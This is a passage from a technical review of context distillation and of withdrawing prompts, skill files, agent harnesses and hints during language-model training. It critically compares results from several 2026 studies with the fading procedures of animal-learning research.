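| Reddit | 20.8 | 78.6 | 84.3 | 79.5 | 77.8 |

The share transferred is between 95% and 102% when compared with retrieval, and between 88% and 92% when compared with the right document. The second comparison measures transfer better because the teacher always had the right document during training. The first is more useful to a company deciding whether to replace its search system, but search failures inflate the student's share.

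Retrieval raised the student's score by 2.3 to 3.3 points on three of the collections. On Reddit, the score fell by 1.7 points. The drop could be chance, or the search may have supplied misleading posts, since many of them are alike. The researchers didn't report the student's score when it was guaranteed the right document, so it could still depend on the documents more than these scores indicate.

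The grading method also affects the result. These scores come from another language model, which judged whether each answer was correct in meaning. When Kujanpää and colleagues instead required the answer to contain the exact reference wording, the average benefit of retrieval to the student rose from 1.6 points to 9. Without a passage to copy from, the student may know a fact but phrase it differently. So the student needed the documents much more for reproducing the wording than for knowing the facts.

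On the New York Times collection, the researchers varied the number of practice questions they generated for each test question, this time with a model built for writing questions, and found that more practice reduced what was left.

| Practice questions per test question | Student alone | Student with retrieval | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 83.0 | 95.8 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 89.0 | 96.2 | 7.2 |
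| 50 | 95.5 | 96.9 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 0.1 |

With retrieval, the student scored almost the same after 5 practice questions as after 200, because it could look up whatever it hadn't learned. Testing only with retrieval would therefore have hidden the effect of the extra practice.

Snell and colleagues had compared distillation with direct training that used far fewer questions. Kujanpää and colleagues gave both methods the same practice questions, and distillation scored about 5 to 10 points higher than training on written answers on all four collections.

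Transfer was less complete when the student had to combine facts. In HotpotQA, a question might require one paragraph to identify a person and another to find that person's birthplace. Each practice question covered only one paragraph. Trained on the larger set of practice questions, the Llama student scored 73.7% without retrieval. The original model scored 53.0% without retrieval and 79.5% with it, so the share transferred was 78%. Retrieval raised the student's score to 82.1%, a residual dependence of 8.4 points. For a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, the share transferred was 68% and the residual dependence was nearly 18 points.

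The students also copied a pattern from the teacher's answers that made sense only with the document. Asked when a man named Faust became chief executive of the firm Eaton Vance, one student gave the correct year but began "According to the text", although there was no text. It had learned to match the teacher's wording, including references to a document that only the teacher had.

### When the student has to continue its own text

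In both experiments, the student learned from responses that a model with the context had written. After training, it has to write its own, so if it makes a mistake early in a math solution, it has to continue from a line the teacher might never have written. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Small differences between the student and the teacher can add up. Suppose the student has a 1% chance at each token of writing something that would never appear in the teacher's responses. Its chance of avoiding this for 100 tokens is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 500 tokens it is less than 1%. A student that matches the teacher almost perfectly on the teacher's text could still spend much of a long response in situations it was not trained on.

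Kujanpää and colleagues partly addressed this by making the practice answers more random than usual. Some answers contained mistakes, but because the student learned the teacher's probabilities instead of copying the tokens, it could learn how the teacher would recover. With less random answers, the student's score fell by 0.5 to 2.5 points on all four collections. However, the mistakes in the practice answers were still not the student's own.

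Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, had the student write the training text itself. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. The student receives a question without the context and writes a complete response.
2. The teacher receives the context, the question and the student's response. It doesn't write a new response, but computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position in the student's.
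3. The computer measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position and takes the average.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce that average, and the next round starts with a new response from the changed student.

This is on-policy training, because the student learns from its own outputs. If the student makes an error in the third line, the teacher's probabilities for the fourth line show how a model with the context would continue after that error. Terrace's pigeons got no such guidance from an unrewarded peck, and their mistakes seemed to have lasting effects on them.

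The loss also swaps the two models in the KL divergence. If x is the question, c the context, y the student's response and t a position in it, the loss at that position is

D_KL( student's probabilities given x and y up to t ‖ teacher's probabilities given c, x and y up to t )

This is the reverse KL. It weights each logarithm by the student's probability, not the teacher's. For a student at 0.5 and 0.5 and a teacher at 0.9 and 0.1, it is

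0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51 nats

The forward KL for the same probabilities was 0.37. The two directions differ more when one model is nearly certain. If the teacher gives 0.99 to one answer and the student is evenly split, the forward KL is 0.64 and the reverse KL is 1.61. If the teacher is evenly split and the student gives 0.99 to one answer, the two values swap. Reverse KL therefore penalizes a student heavily for giving probability to answers the teacher would avoid, but less for settling on one of several answers the teacher would accept.

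Ye and colleagues calculated the divergence over only the student's 256 most likely tokens at each position, whereas Askell and colleagues had kept the teacher's 50 most likely. Using the student's list may leave out tokens to which only the teacher gives a high probability.

Ye and colleagues argue that forward KL makes a student spread its probabilities too broadly when it can't fully reproduce the teacher, which can lead to made-up answers. But Kujanpää and colleagues had found that reverse KL did worse than forward KL on all four collections when applied to their fixed practice answers. Ye and colleagues compared forward KL on the teacher's text with reverse KL on the student's text, so their results can show that the two changes together work better, but not how much each contributes.

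### Distilling medical and safety prompts

One distilled context was a system prompt for medical questions, with instructions to analyze the options carefully and explain the choice. Another was a prompt for judging whether a post was offensive or hateful, with guidelines on topics such as sarcasm and the difference between fact and opinion. The teacher was a frozen model of the same size as the student. The table shows accuracy on 500 test questions for each task. "Off-policy" means training on the teacher's text with forward KL.

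| Task and model | Original without the system prompt | Original with the system prompt | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical, Llama 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
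| Safety, Qwen 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

The on-policy student scored 1.1 to 5.3 points higher than the off-policy one in five of the six rows and 0.2 points lower in the other. Both kinds of student scored higher without the system prompt than the original model did with it.

The share transferred for the on-policy students is between 135% and 256%, which is too high to reflect transfer alone. The medical system prompt raised the original Llama 8B model's score by 3.8 points, while the student gained 8.3, so at least 4.5 points of the student's gain must have come from something other than matching the prompted score.

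Practice is one likely source of the gain. The students trained on questions from the same datasets as the test, though without the correct answers, while the original models had only the system prompt. Ye and colleagues give a similar explanation for another of their experiments. The smaller Llama model's first safety score also suggests that some of the gain had little to do with judgment. The model got only 30.7% on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would get about half right. It may have refused to answer or failed to use the required format, and a student can learn to use the right format without getting better at recognizing hate speech.

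The researchers also selected results in a way that favored the students. They saved a version every two steps over 50 training steps and reported the average of the three that scored highest on the test questions. They made no such selection for the original models. With 500 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by two points, so some of the students' advantage over the original models is probably luck, though luck is unlikely to explain differences of 10 points or more. This bias affects the comparison between the two kinds of student less if the researchers selected both the same way.

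Ye and colleagues didn't report how the students performed with the system prompt restored, so we can't calculate their residual dependence. A student that outperforms the prompted teacher might still improve with the prompt, as some of Bhargava and colleagues' students did, or get worse, as the Llama 2 chat model did on harmless requests when its safety prompt was restored.

In another experiment, the context was a list of lessons that a model had written after trying earlier problems. On Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target, the original 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 9.4% of the time without the lessons and 48.4% with them. The on-policy student reached 53.9% without the lessons.

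Lessons from a larger model could also help smaller models that couldn't use them directly. Putting an 8-billion-parameter model's math lessons in the smaller models' input could make their performance worse. But the smaller models improved when the larger model kept the lessons in its own input and acted as the teacher, because they were learning from what it could do with the lessons. The share transferred doesn't apply here, because the lessons hadn't helped the smaller models before training.

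### Effects on other tasks

Distilling a context can damage unrelated abilities. After Kujanpää and colleagues distilled their documents, the Llama model's average on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell from 38.3% to 34.0%. They raised it to 37.2% by mixing in unrelated instructions and training the student to respond to those as the original model did, while losing little of what the student had learned from the documents.

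On-policy training may cause less damage because it starts from responses the student already tends to write. Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter teacher into a 3-billion-parameter student, then tested the student on the medical questions. The on-policy student did about as well as before training, and about 4 points better than the off-policy one. The differences were smaller on a test of following precise instructions. After training on lessons for Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, the on-policy student scored 66.7% and the off-policy one 65.4%, compared with 67.3% for the original model. When the lessons were for math or Sokoban, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

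These tests show whether the student can still do other tasks, but they don't directly show whether the distilled behavior appears only where it should. A student could answer medical questions as accurately as before and still add unwanted comments about the questions' tone. Snell and colleagues tested this more directly by checking whether an altered fact had changed answers about other facts.

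Ye and colleagues also tried updating the teacher along with the student, as prompt pursuit does. Sokoban accuracy was 18.8%, compared with 53.9% with a frozen teacher, and medical accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter model was 50.0% instead of 56.8%. Training sometimes became unstable, because any error in the student also changed the teacher it was learning from. A moving teacher isn't always harmful, since prompt pursuit improved instruction following, though with different tasks and training text. Other researchers have reduced the instability by using a running average of the student's weights as the teacher, so that the teacher changes more slowly.

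## Language-model agents trained while their help is withdrawn

In most of the distillation experiments, the student worked without the context from the start of training. In 2026, several groups instead put help in a model's input and removed it in stages during training, which is much closer to what Terrace did with color. Most of their models were agents, language models that carry out a task by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing the next one.

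### Skill files and a shrinking budget

In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave agents skill files, short documents that each give advice about one kind of task. For example, the cleaning file for a text-based household game lists the steps in order: find the object, clean it at the sink, carry it to its destination and put it down. The skill files are the prompt, and the natural cue is the task itself and whatever the agent can see in the game.

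The agents learned by reinforcement learning. An agent tried each household task eight times, and training then made the actions in its better attempts more probable and those in its worse attempts less probable. Lu and colleagues divided this training into stages and allowed fewer files in the agent's input at each one. With N files and K stages, the limit in stage s is

N × (K − s) ÷ (K − 1)

rounded up. For six files and three stages, the limits are 6, 3 and 0. Training lasted at most 180 steps, so each stage took up to 60.

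To choose which files to keep, the researchers tested the agent every ten steps on tasks matched to each file and calculated

helpfulness = success with skill files − success without them

They removed any file that scored zero or less and kept the highest-scoring of the rest, up to the limit. If the limit was three and the files scored 12, 8, 5, 3, 0 and −2, the first three would stay.

Helpfulness measures how much the agent still depends on its help, during training and separately for each kind of task. Lu and colleagues used it to decide what to withdraw, so the agent kept the help it still depended on most. Rewarded probes had sped up fading for Fields's pigeons, but the tests of helpfulness didn't reduce the agent's dependence because they didn't change its weights.

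A low helpfulness score can mean that the agent no longer needs a file or that it hasn't yet learned to use it. Helpfulness was low at first, rose as the agents learned to follow the files, and later fell again. A rule that removes files when their score is zero could therefore remove one before the agent has learned to use it. The scores also didn't affect the last step, because the limit on files fell to zero at a set time, however much the agent still depended on the remaining files.

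### The agents without their skill files

Lu and colleagues tested the agents on ALFWorld (the household game), questions that the agent answers with a search engine, and WebShop (a simulated online store). They used models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of successes or correct answers. AgentOCR is a similar training method without skill files, and SkillRL keeps the files in the input permanently.

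| Task and model | Before training | AgentOCR | SkillRL, with files | Files withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld, 3B | 17.6 | 78.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 21.1 | 81.2 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| Search, 3B | 12.7 | 34.2 | 38.9 | 40.8 |
| Search, 7B | 14.0 | 40.1 | 47.1 | 44.4 |
| WebShop, 3B | 6.3 | 56.3 | Not reported | 66.4 |
| WebShop, 7B | 7.8 | 59.3 | Not reported | 74.2 |

Agents whose files had been withdrawn beat AgentOCR in every row of the results table. They also beat SkillRL at the smaller model size, though the researchers ran a reduced version of SkillRL at that size. At the larger size, the agents matched SkillRL on ALFWorld but scored 2.7 points lower on search questions.

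The share transferred is useless here. Before training, skill files raised the 3B model's ALFWorld score only from 17.6% to 23.8%, so the formula gives more than 1,100%. Nearly all of the improvement came from practice. To measure how much the files added, the researchers trained the same agent with no files at any stage. It reached 78.9%, 9 points below the agent whose files were withdrawn during training.

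They also varied the schedule and the rule for choosing files, and tested most of the resulting agents both with and without files:

| Files allowed in each stage | With files | Without files | Residual dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 3, 0 | 86.3 | 87.9 | −1.6 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 85.9 | 72.6 | 13.3 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3 | 71.1 | −0.8 |
| 0, 0, 0 | Not reported | 78.9 | Unknown |
| 6, 3, 0, keeping unhelpful files | 81.6 | 78.9 | 2.7 |
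| 6, 3, 0, choosing files at random | 76.6 | 62.9 | 13.7 |

The agent in the second row kept a limit of six files, though the researchers still removed files that didn't help. With files available, it did about as well as the agent whose limit fell to zero, but without them it did worse than an agent that had never had any. Its losses on some tasks were much larger than the average, and its success at heating objects fell from 95.2% to 25.8%. Another agent kept all six files whether or not they helped, and it lost 12.3 points without them. Typically developing children who learned with a color prompt had also done worse than those who never had one.

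The five-stage schedule left almost no residual dependence, but the agent trained on it performed poorly with or without files. This is the misleading case described earlier, in which the difference is small because the agent failed to learn. The result also fits poorly with the researchers' theory, which favors small changes between stages. But if total training was the same across schedules, each of the five stages was shorter, so the agent had less practice without any files, which could explain its poor performance.

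The result for random selection is harder to explain, because the agent still depended heavily on the files even though none should have been left in the last stage under that rule either. The table gives a single score for each condition, so some of these differences could come from an unlucky training run.

For the main method, giving the files back made little difference on average, but lowered success on heating tasks by 8.9 points and raised success on cooling tasks by 4.1. On WebShop, both sizes of agent bought the right product 2.3 points more often without the files, a difference of three tasks out of 128. But both did slightly better with the files on a score that gives partial credit. For the search questions, Lu and colleagues tracked both conditions during training but reported final scores only without the files.

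### Rewarding success without the files

*SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results for the same method. With a 7B model that read text instead of images, it reports 85.9% on ALFWorld and 70.9% on WebShop, three to four points below the original figures. Until the schedule removed the files, the agent also did considerably better with them than without them throughout training.

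They blame the way the agent was rewarded. At any point in training, all attempts at a task had the same files in the input, so an attempt that succeeded only because of the files received the same reward as one that would have succeeded without them. Teachers who reward prompted and unprompted answers equally have a similar problem.

Lin and colleagues therefore had the agent try each task both with and without the files in the same round. When it did better with the files, training added a bonus to the attempts without them and subtracted the same amount from the attempts with them. The bonus grew with the difference in performance and fell to zero when there was no difference. They also removed a file when this difference, smoothed over several tests, fell below zero.

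This resembles differential reinforcement. Without files, the agent reached 90.6% on ALFWorld and 74.0% on WebShop, and toward the end of training it did slightly better without them than with. But it scored 88.5% on the simplest kind of household task, compared with 100% for the older method. Lin and colleagues suggest that there was too little difference on easy tasks to guide the training.

Their results also include GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses no skill files. It scored 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop. An agent can evidently score this high on ALFWorld without skill files, so a high final score is weak evidence that the files' contents ended up in its weights.

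An agent may also need to keep using some files. In *Skill0.5*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent with fixed habits may ignore instructions for unfamiliar tasks. They train general advice into the weights but leave task-specific files in the input. On easy tasks, they calculate the same difference between success with and without these files, and penalize the agent when that difference is too small. *SkillCore* (2026) similarly removes general skills from its training examples but keeps some examples of agents looking up specialized ones. In both methods, specialized files are more like Snell and colleagues' task numbers, which a developer would want the model to keep obeying.

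### A harness removed in layers

The software around an agent can supply more than advice. This software, called a harness, gives the model its tools, keeps track of what it has done, tells it what to do next and checks its work. Yang, Chai and Wen (2026), in *Harness Annealing*, asked whether a model could learn to make some of these decisions itself. Their agents answered questions about how a large collection of computer code works, using one of four levels of support:

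- Tools only: the agent can search and read the code, with basic safeguards and a limit on how much text it can use.
- State: the harness also provides recent history and a list of progress, and detects repeated actions.
- Workflow: the harness also directs the agent to locate the relevant code, read it, connect the evidence and then answer.
- Verification: the harness also checks draft answers, may reject one that is short, uncertain or unsupported, and allows up to two further searches to repair it.

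The researchers removed the last three kinds of support but kept the tools throughout. An agent can't read code without a way to open files, so the tools are part of the ordinary situation, like the worksheet where a student writes a name.

Unlike the skill-file agents, these models learned by imitation. Yang and colleagues trained models with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters on records of a much stronger model, GPT-5.5, working on 464 questions under each level of support.

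If the harness rejects a draft and GPT-5.5 then looks for more evidence, a model trained to imitate this successful work may learn to search after a rejection, but not to recognize on its own when it has too little evidence. The researchers therefore used fixed rules to turn judgments such as whether the evidence was sufficient into text that the model had to write before acting. The task, earlier steps and evidence stayed in the model's input.

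When they instead trained the 9B model on whole records from the full harness, it scored 62.2 out of 100 with that harness and 16.5 with tools only. The original model had scored 66.8 and 59.9, so residual dependence rose from about 7 points to 46. But some of the drop in the tools-only score must have another cause, because training on whole tools-only records also gave a score of just 32.5 with tools only. Training on the rewritten records worked far better, although it also differed from training on whole records in the amount of text and the number of updates.

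Starting from a model trained on rewritten full-harness records, Yang and colleagues added three stages. The table shows the mixture of training text for the 9B model:

| Stage | New records | New records with cues removed | Older records with more support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: without verification | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 2: also without workflow | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 3: tools only | 50% | None | 50% |

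Training on the older records, a technique called replay, is meant to preserve what the model learned earlier. Cue dropout, the researchers' term for removing cues, means deleting the harness's instructions from a record but keeping the response that the model should imitate. In stage 1, for example, this removes the workflow instructions, so the model has to produce an organized investigation without being told the steps. For records with cues removed, the method is close to context distillation.

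Even in the last stage, half of the training text came from records with more support than tools alone, whereas the skill-file agents had no files throughout their last stage.

### Every model with every level of support

After each stage, Yang and colleagues tested the model at each of the four levels of support. GPT-5.5 scored each final answer from 5 to 100 by comparing it with a reference answer. The table shows the 9B model's average score on SWE-QA, a set of 720 questions.

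| Model | Tools only | With state | With workflow | Full harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 59.9 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 66.8 |
| After full-harness records | 72.0 | 75.9 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| After stage 1 | 77.4 | 77.2 | 75.1 | 75.7 |
| After stage 2 | 77.0 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| After stage 3 | 76.3 | 75.1 | 74.4 | 74.2 |

Training on the full-harness records roughly halved the model's residual dependence on the harness, from 6.9 points to 3.7, and its tools-only score was slightly higher after stage 1 than before. Withdrawing more support didn't help on these questions. The tools-only score was highest after stage 1, before the model had trained on any tools-only records, and stage 3 lowered scores at every level of support.

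SWE-QA-Pro, a second set of 260 questions, gives the clearest example of transfer. Between the full-harness training and the end of stage 2, the 9B model's tools-only score rose from 74.6 to 77.7, while its full-harness score stayed at 78.3. The difference shrank from 3.6 points to 0.6 because the model improved when it had only the tools.

The 35B model had less to transfer. Even before training, it scored higher on SWE-QA with tools alone (78.1) than with the full harness (76.2). On SWE-QA-Pro, its residual dependence fell from 2.1 points after the full-harness training to −1.3 after stage 2, but more than half of this drop came from a lower score with the harness.

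These differences of a few points come from one training run per model size. The later models had also trained for longer, and Yang and colleagues had no comparison model with the same amount of training in a different order. They acknowledge that they can't attribute the improvement to the gradual withdrawal, or separate the effects of replay from those of cue removal. A 9B model trained only on rewritten tools-only records, with no withdrawal, scored 77.5 on SWE-QA-Pro, almost the same as after stage 2.

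### Decisions the harness used to make

Yang and colleagues distinguish what a training stage is meant to teach from what the model has demonstrably learned. They name each model after its stage's target, such as organizing an investigation without a prescribed workflow, but say explicitly that the name doesn't establish success. They count a model as having taken over a decision from the harness only if it keeps up its performance once the harness's support is gone and its behavior shows that it is making the decision itself.

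Each training target had its own test condition. The model trained on full-harness records was tested without verification, the stage 1 model without verification or workflow, and the stage 2 model with tools only. Their scores on SWE-QA were 77.5, 77.2 and 77.0, all far above the original model's scores with the same support. But both the model and the level of support changed from one score to the next, so we can't tell from them what any one stage contributed. The judge saw only the final answers, and a model can give a good answer without having checked its evidence.

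To test the decisions directly, the researchers took 395 points from earlier runs at which the 9B model had either continued by using another tool or stopped by giving its final answer. They deleted the harness's cues from the input and tested whether each model would make the same choice as in the original run. They scored the models by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to continuing and stopping. A model that always continued would be right at 319 of the 395 points, or 81%, but would score 45 out of 100.

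The score with the cues deleted was 64.4 after the full-harness training and rose to 78.1, 84.0 and 87.8 over the three stages. The score with all the cues present fell from 95.7 to 94.0. Residual dependence, the gap between the two scores, fell from 31.3 points to 6.2. On this measure, the model still depended slightly on the cues after stage 3, although it was already answering SWE-QA better without the harness than with it.

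The decision test is easier than working alone because, at each point, the model received the reasoning from the original run and only had to choose the next action. Earlier messages in the input could still carry traces of the harness's guidance. The test is good evidence that the choice to stop came to depend less on the harness's cues, but it doesn't show that the model could have reached that choice through its own reasoning.

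### Hints withdrawn one problem at a time

Reinforcement learning can get stuck on hard math problems. If a model tries a problem 16 times and fails every time, none of its attempts scores higher than the others, so training has nothing to strengthen, just as the father had nothing to praise. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) add parts of the solution to the problem until the model sometimes succeeds, then remove those parts.

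One of their examples is a puzzle about chickens, rabbits and geese. At night, the chickens hide their heads and each goose stands on one foot, yet the difference between the number of feet and the number of heads is the same as by day. There are 56 feet by day, and the model must work out how many heads are visible at night. The crucial step is seeing that there are as many geese as chickens. Without hints, the model failed all 16 times, but with three hints, including this step, it succeeded seven times.

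The researchers had a stronger language model divide each solution into pieces and rate each piece from 1 to 5, according to how original and difficult it was and how much later steps depended on it. The number of pieces added to a problem depended on how often the model could already solve it:

- Up to 15% of attempts: three pieces.
- Over 15% and up to 35%: one piece.
- Over 35%: none.

The researchers then removed a problem's lowest-rated remaining piece every second time that problem came up in training. A problem that started with three pieces therefore had none after coming up six times, and the model kept practicing it without hints.

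This rule removes hints according to how often the model has practiced a problem, so a problem the model still always fails loses its hints as quickly as one it has mastered. Fang and colleagues chose the fixed schedule for simplicity, since checking the model's progress on every problem would take much more computing. Skill-file helpfulness scores provide such a check, but only for whole categories of tasks.

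After training, the researchers tested the models without hints on six sets of math problems. The average score of their best small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 55.5% to 62.6%. It rose to 60.8%, about three quarters of that gain, when the hints were never withdrawn during training. A 7B model originally scored 53.4%. It scored 58.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning without hints, and 62.9% when trained with the full method instead.

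Permanent hints did much less damage here than a permanent limit of six skill files on ALFWorld. This may be because the easier problems never had hints, so the model practiced working alone even when the researchers didn't withdraw the hints from the harder ones. Each hint was also specific to one training problem, whereas the same skill files were useful for many tasks, so the agent could come to rely on them.

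Fang and colleagues argue that the lower score with permanent hints is evidence that reinforcement learning does not make a model depend on hints. But a model that depended on hints would also do worse when tested without them, so the result fits dependence at least as well. It does suggest that withdrawing the hints limits this dependence.

They don't report giving a trained model hints again in a test, so its residual dependence is unknown. A large value would also be hard to interpret, because these hints reveal part of the solution. Even someone good at algebra will solve the animal puzzle more often after being told there are as many geese as chickens.

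## Whether removal has to be gradual

The harness experiment did not show whether the models improved because their support was removed gradually or because they trained for longer. To find out, researchers have to keep the support and the total training the same and change only the removal schedule, much as Terrace did when he removed color abruptly for some pigeons and faded it for others. Several experiments on neural networks come close to this, but their results conflict.

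### An attention bias that can be turned down

*Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case for gradual removal. The aid in that study was a component inside the network, so it resembles a text prompt less closely than skill files or hints do.

At each position in a text, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) computes a score for every earlier token and draws more information from the tokens with higher scores. The researchers added a term to this score:

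score = match between the two tokens + gate × bias

The bias depends on how far apart the tokens are, so it can steer the network toward the previous token, for example. The gate is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the bias counts. Turning the gate down to zero removes the aid without changing the input.

The main task was associative recall. The network receives pairs such as B 7, K 2, F 9, then a single K, and has to output 2. Each value comes right after its key, which is probably why a bias based on distance helps.

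For the gradual fade, the researchers held the gate at 0.5 for 600 training steps, lowered it evenly to zero over the next 450, and kept it there until step 3,600. The table shows accuracy with the gate at zero, averaged over five runs.

| How the researchers set the gate | Accuracy without the bias |
| --- | --- |
| Gradual fade, ending at step 1,050 | 73.4% |
| Sudden switch to zero at step 1,050 | 29.3% |
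| Sudden switch to zero at step 600 | 9.7% |
| Zero throughout | 9.1% |
| Adjusted freely by training | 9.5% |
| Adjusted freely, then 2,550 extra steps at zero | 17.8% |

The network whose gate training could adjust freely got 77.2% right with the bias, so its residual dependence was about 68 percentage points.

Extra practice without the bias can't explain the advantage of the gradual fade. The network that lost its bias suddenly at step 1,050 had just as many steps without it as the gradually faded network, and the one that lost it at step 600 had more. Waiting to remove the bias until the network was fully trained didn't help much.

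The exact shape of the fade mattered less. Among several curves with the same start and end, three smooth ones gave 74.9% to 76.4%, though a fourth gave unstable results. Lowering the gate in two jumps gave only 21.2%. But the most successful skill-file schedule in *SKILL0* also had two drops, so a step that is too large for one learner may suit another.

When the researchers switched the bias back on after a gradual fade, accuracy fell slightly, to 69.4%. In a larger network it fell from 73.1% to 43.2%. Residual dependence was therefore negative, but training had never adjusted the restored gate's strength, so these results are weak evidence of how restoring a well-chosen aid would affect accuracy.

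### Tasks with and without an advantage for fading

A second task, Markov induction, gave similar results. When a token appears again, the network has to predict what usually follows it. After a gradual fade, networks running without the bias scored 83.0%, 92.0% and 96.9% at repeat probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The scores of networks with a freely adjusted gate fell much more when the bias was removed, especially at 0.2.

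Fading made little difference on linear regression, where the network sees example inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule and predicts the output for a new input. The error was 0.0646 after a gradual fade and 0.0722 for a network trained without the bias. A network with a freely adjusted gate still came to depend on the bias, and its error rose from 0.0656 to 0.1296 when the bias was removed. So an aid can create dependence even on a task the learner could have mastered alone.

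Yang, Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by thinking of the best weights as a target that moves when the gate changes. For a small change, roughly,

shift in the best weights ≈ change in the gate × sensitivity of the best weights to the gate

The gradual fade lowers the gate by about 0.001 per training step (0.5 ÷ 450), so the network can adjust as the gate changes. A sudden switch lowers it by 0.5 in one step, which is 450 times as much. The network may then be so far from the best weights for a zero gate that further training doesn't lead toward them. This isn't a problem on linear regression, because training can find good weights for a zero gate from a random start.

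This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure the sensitivity, and what they found inside three of the networks fits it only partly. They checked every 300 steps for signs that the network had built its own way of retrieving the answer. In all three networks, one sign first appeared at step 1,200 and another at step 1,500. The researchers conclude that the mechanism became established after the bias had gone. The first sign could have emerged during the fade, since the previous check was at step 900, but the second must have emerged afterward. If the network had been keeping up with the target, one might expect it to be retrieving answers well by the time the gate reached zero. The line in the pigeon example also reached full strength only after the red had gone.

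The largest of these networks had about 265,000 parameters, and all the tasks were artificial. The experiment shows that a gradual schedule can be decisive, but not how often it is in models people use.

### Removing written reasoning a few tokens at a time

Gradual removal had already worked for the steps that language models write out to help themselves reach an answer. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) tried to train models to answer without these steps.

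For 12 × 34, their model first learned to write the partial products, 48 + 360, and then the answer, 408. The researchers deleted the first token of this working from the training examples and continued training, then deleted the next, and so on until only the answer was left. Multiplying two seven-digit numbers took 148 tokens of working, and deleting eight tokens per pass through the data removed all of them after about 19 passes.

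GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) learned this way to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. When trained on answers alone, it got none of the nine-digit problems right and 29% of the four-digit ones.

On the seven-digit problems, deleting 16 tokens per pass worked less well than deleting eight. In about 2% of cases, the researchers deleted more tokens than the schedule required, which gave the model a little practice at later stages. Without this practice, the model did worse, and even a perfectly trained model would suddenly make many more errors when the next token was deleted.

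Transfer was much less complete for school math problems. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, got 51% right after gradual removal, compared with 38% after training on answers alone and 68% when it could write the steps, so gradual removal recovered about 43% of the benefit of writing them. The corresponding scores for Phi-3 were 31%, 28% and 74%, so gradual removal recovered only about 7% of the benefit.

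Removal doesn't always have to be gradual, even for reasoning. Snell and colleagues deleted all the reasoning steps at once, and their small model still learned to add eight-digit numbers. Deng and colleagues didn't compare gradual with sudden removal on multiplication, so their results show that a slower schedule beat a faster one, not that sudden removal would have failed.

### Parity hints in order and in mixed order

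*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the order of removal matters if the learner sees the same kinds of examples either way. It uses parity, a task that is easy to state but very hard to learn from answers alone.

The network receives 25 bits. Only twelve affect the answer, and nothing in the input marks which ones. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those twelve are 1, and 0 otherwise. The researchers also made 10% of the training answers wrong.

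They added 11 hints to help the network. The first hint gave the parity of the first relevant bit, the second gave the parity of the first two, and so on. Suppose only three bits mattered, and they were 1, 0 and 1. The hints would be 1 and 1, and the answer would be 0. Given the second hint, the network needs only the third bit to get the answer.

They trained networks in three ways, each for 600,000 steps:

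- No hints: every hint was replaced by a random bit from the beginning.
- Ordered removal: the network started with all 11 hints and lost one at each of 11 later stages, starting with the most informative.
- Mixed order: each small batch of examples came from one of the same 12 stages, chosen at random.

In both hint conditions, about a twelfth of the training had no hints. The researchers then tested all the networks with random bits in place of the hints. Networks that never had hints failed to learn parity, but networks in both hint conditions, ordered removal and mixed order, learned it.

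So the network needed the help and practice with different amounts of it, but the amounts didn't have to decrease over time. With only three runs per condition, the experiment can't rule out a modest difference in how reliably the two methods work. But it shows that success after gradual removal isn't enough to establish that the order caused it.

### Why the hints make parity learnable

Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found 11 of the 12 relevant bits still does no better than chance. The last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and it changes the answer. Almost no small change to the weights improves the predictions, so training has little to guide it toward the right 12 bits among about 5.2 million ways to choose 12 from 25.

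With all the hints, the answer depends only on the last hint and one relevant bit, so there are 25 candidates for that bit. Once the network has found it and loses the last hint, it has to find one more among the remaining 24. Continuing this way takes 25 + 24 + … + 14 candidates, or 234 in all. A network doesn't test candidates one by one, but the count gives an idea of how much easier the problem becomes in stages.

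Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this for a very simplified one-layer transformer. In their proof, the network first learns to write out the parities one after another. The researchers then remove these steps one at a time, and the network learns to give the final parity directly for every possible input. The computation needed grows only as a power of the number of bits. But when there are only final answers to learn from, parity is hard for a broad class of methods that resemble ordinary training.

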